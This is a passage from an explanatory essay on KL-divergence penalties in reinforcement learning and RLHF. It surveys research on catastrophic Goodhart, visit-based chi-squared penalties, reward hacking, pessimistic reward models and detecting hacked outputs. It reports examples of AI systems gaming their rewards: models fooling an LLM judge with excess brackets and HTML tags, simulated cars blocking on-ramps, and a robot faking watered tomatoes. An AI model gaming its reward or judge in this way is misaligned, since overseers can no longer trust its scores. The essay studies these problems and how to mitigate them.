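| Press the button | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |

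The minimums add up to 0.8, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. An agent with a finite divergence from this imitator can never press the button. If the correct model of the people is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. KL(agent||imitator) is then at least as large as KL(agent||people), so a limit on the first also limits the second.

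The imitator asks less often as it learns. In earlier work, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time. But a robot in a burning building may have nobody to ask. The exact imitator is also impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested an approximation. For norms, a designer could run AIRL several times on the same demonstrations and use the lowest probability that any run gives each action. Peschl's runs disagreed enough for this to matter. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such ensembles where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

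### When an extreme reward pays for a rare outcome

Even a perfect reference can't hold an agent in place if the reward's errors are large enough. Suppose an agent raises the probability of some outcome from one in a trillion to 1%, and keeps everything else in proportion. Its divergence from the reference is

0.01 ln(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 ln 0.99 ≈ 0.22 nats

If each nat costs one point of reward, the change is worthwhile when the outcome earns more than 22 points above the average.

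Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this becomes a general problem. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of the behaviour and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

eᵗˣ P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves any average proxy reward we name with a divergence as small as we like. The proof raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold x to c/x, which adds roughly c or more to the average. The divergence is about

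(c/x) ln[(c/x)/P(U > x)]

With c = 10 and a threshold of one million, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats if P(U > x) falls as x⁻³, and a higher threshold makes it smaller. If P(U > x) falls as e⁻ˣ, the divergence is about 10 nats however high the threshold is. So with a light-tailed reward, a small divergence allows only a small gain.

If V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence also has almost the same average V as the reference, so its huge proxy reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But they also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's average V grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

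Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of rewards from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible sequence, so more extreme rewards may exist.

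Light tails don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in reward models depend on V, which would break the independence assumption behind their encouraging result. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every value of V but is nonzero only when V is between −1 and 1. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from large positive errors on mediocre outputs, so stronger selection never pushes the average V above 1.

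The warehouse robot can spend at most 100 steps on the goal tile, so its task reward is bounded and can't have a heavy tail. But bounding a reward can be harmful. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If a designer caps its rewards, the agent has no incentive to increase very large gains or reduce very large losses.

An error in the learned reward f can do damage even without a heavy tail, because it changes the reference distribution p_f. Overrating one trajectory by 20 points multiplies its probability under p_f by e²⁰ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the trajectory is rare enough for the rescaling to be negligible, the penalty for following it falls by 20 nats.

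### Small departures that add up

A penalty on actions can also be too weak when many small departures together lead to a bad state. Suppose a patient's glucose level rises or falls by one unit after each dose of insulin, with equal probability under the reference policy. A policy that makes the level fall 55% of the time diverges by only 0.005 nats per step, but after 1,000 steps the level is on average 100 units lower, more than three standard deviations below the reference's average. Peschl's trajectory penalty would add these divergences up to 5 nats. But the task reward also accumulates over the 1,000 steps, so with equal weights an extra 0.005 points per step would be enough to offset the penalty.

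Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalising changes in how often the agent visits each state, or each state-action pair, instead of changes in its action probabilities. They also recommend the chi-squared divergence in place of KL. If μ is the agent's distribution of visits and μ₀ the reference's, it is

χ²(μ||μ₀) = E_μ[μ(s,a)/μ₀(s,a)] − 1

KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, while chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. Raising an outcome's probability from one in a trillion to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.22 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 100 million.

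Their theorem concerns a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is r on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Measuring gains over the reference in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to give this kind of guarantee in general. Their guarantee requires rewards with finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions don't have.

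They tested the penalties in simulators where the proxy reward leaves out something important. In the traffic simulator, rewarding average speed teaches self-driving cars to block the on-ramps so that the motorway stays clear. In the glucose simulator, the proxy gives more weight to saving money on insulin than to the patient's health. In another, a robot in a small grid should water tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a spot that makes all the tomatoes appear watered. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, where higher is better.

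| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The result is clearest for glucose, where the action penalty prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the reference. The visit penalties recovered most of the improvement available from training on the true reward, which scored −43.4. The visit penalties in the table count state-action pairs. Counting only states worked better in the pandemic simulator but worse in traffic, where chi-squared on states scored −2.18, well below the simple action penalty. The table also uses the penalty strength that scored best on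 the true reward for each method, which a designer can't do without knowing that reward.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. In the single-prompt setting, a chi-squared penalty did slightly better than a KL penalty, with a true reward of 16.94 compared with 16.81.

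A stronger penalty on visits, such as the chi-squared divergence, would discourage Peschl's robot from doing its job as well as from breaking norms, because its demonstrators neglected the goal tile. If they spent 1% of their time there and the robot's job requires 60%, the KL divergence between these two splits is 2.1 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is 35.

### When no penalty strength works

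*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests whether one penalty strength can suppress reward hacking and still let the policy improve. An agent hacks its reward when it earns proxy reward at the expense of the intended goal. The paper compares a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. A penalty strength is useful only if it gives the policy trained on the true reward the highest score.

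Suppose the reference, hacking and intended policies earn proxy rewards of 10, 30 and 14, and the hacking and intended policies have divergences of 4 and 2 from the reference. The intended policy beats the reference only if the penalty is below 2 points per unit of divergence, and it beats the hacking policy only if the penalty is above 8, so no penalty strength makes it the best of the three. If the hacking policy's divergence were 20, any strength between 0.89 and 2 would work. The penalty can favour the intended policy over both others only if hacking takes the agent much further from the reference than real improvement does.

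Opryshko and colleagues made this comparison in four grid worlds, using ten random seeds and penalties on visits. When the policies chose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated values, a suitable penalty strength existed for every seed in one world and for no seed in the other three. When the policies took the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally moved at random, the share of seeds with a suitable strength ranged from 0% to 60% for the square root of chi-squared and from 0% to 50% for KL. However, they compared only fixed policies. An agent trained with the penalty might find a fourth policy that improves on the reference without hacking.

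Their own method uses no reference policy. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent simulates its training with and without that experience and scores both resulting policies using its current estimate of the reward. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. But the agent needs initial data free of hacking, and it will accept a hack that already scores highly under its current estimate.

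### Where language-model developers keep the penalty

Recent papers on language models differ on whether the standard objective includes a KL term. Most concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as "commonly added" in this setting. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes it to limit drift and stabilise training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) omits it from the objective and describes exact checks as reliable and "not directly manipulable by the policy". According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), developers training on a reward model often add the penalty to preserve fluency and diversity.

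*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The paper also suggests why practice varies, based on experiments that trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems, with either a rule or another language model judging correctness. The table shows the models' accuracy on test problems.

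| Judge and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule scored the answers, the KL penalty held the smaller model back and made little difference to the larger one. When a language model judged them, training without the penalty ruined the larger model, and the penalty prevented this. Without it, models learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The rule could also be exploited, because it rewarded correct formatting too, and the smaller model focused on that at the expense of correct answers.

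Ackermann and colleagues propose the gradient penalty in the last column. It penalises the squared length of the gradient that training follows, which steers the model away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. The theory assumes continuous actions, but a language model's words are discrete. The method could also still lead to a peak that is broad but wrong.

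Ackermann and colleagues also tested replacing the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. On a summarisation task, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Doing the same when the reference model encodes norms would be risky. They show that the best policy after i rounds of training is the one a single round would produce with the penalty divided by i, so ten rounds would reduce the penalty for departing from the original norm distribution to a tenth.

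### Making the reward pessimistic

Another approach is to correct the reward so that the agent can depart from the reference safely. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train an ordinary reward model on human comparisons. They then repeatedly sample several answers from a language model, pick the one the reward model scores highest, and adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a typical answer's. The reward model must still predict the human comparisons well, which keeps it from becoming too pessimistic.

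They trained a one-billion-parameter model to write summaries, and another language model compared the results with summaries written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The final policy was slightly better than the one trained in the usual way, although its divergence was about 12 times as large. The size of the divergence is therefore not a reliable sign of how well a policy behaves, as the silent teacher's small divergence also showed. The improvement is too small to show that the pessimistic method is better, and Xu and colleagues tested only small models.

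Pessimistic rewards and gradient penalties can replace a KL term that is meant to guard against a bad reward. But Peschl's reference policy contains the norms, so replacing the KL term with a gradient penalty on the task reward would leave the robot with no information about what people do. A pessimistic task reward would help only if its training data included judgements about the norms.

Maximum entropy IRL can also help to find reward hacking after training. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a tuned language model with the original and treat the tuned model as the optimal policy for an unknown reward with a KL penalty. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. They train a separate network to estimate this reward from samples, split its score into interpretable features, and look for features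 that are unusually active in known examples of hacking. They report that these features identify hacked outputs with over 90% precision, and that removing or penalising them reduces hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. The method needs examples of the hacking it is meant to detect, and a designer won't have these if nobody has noticed the agent breaking the norm.
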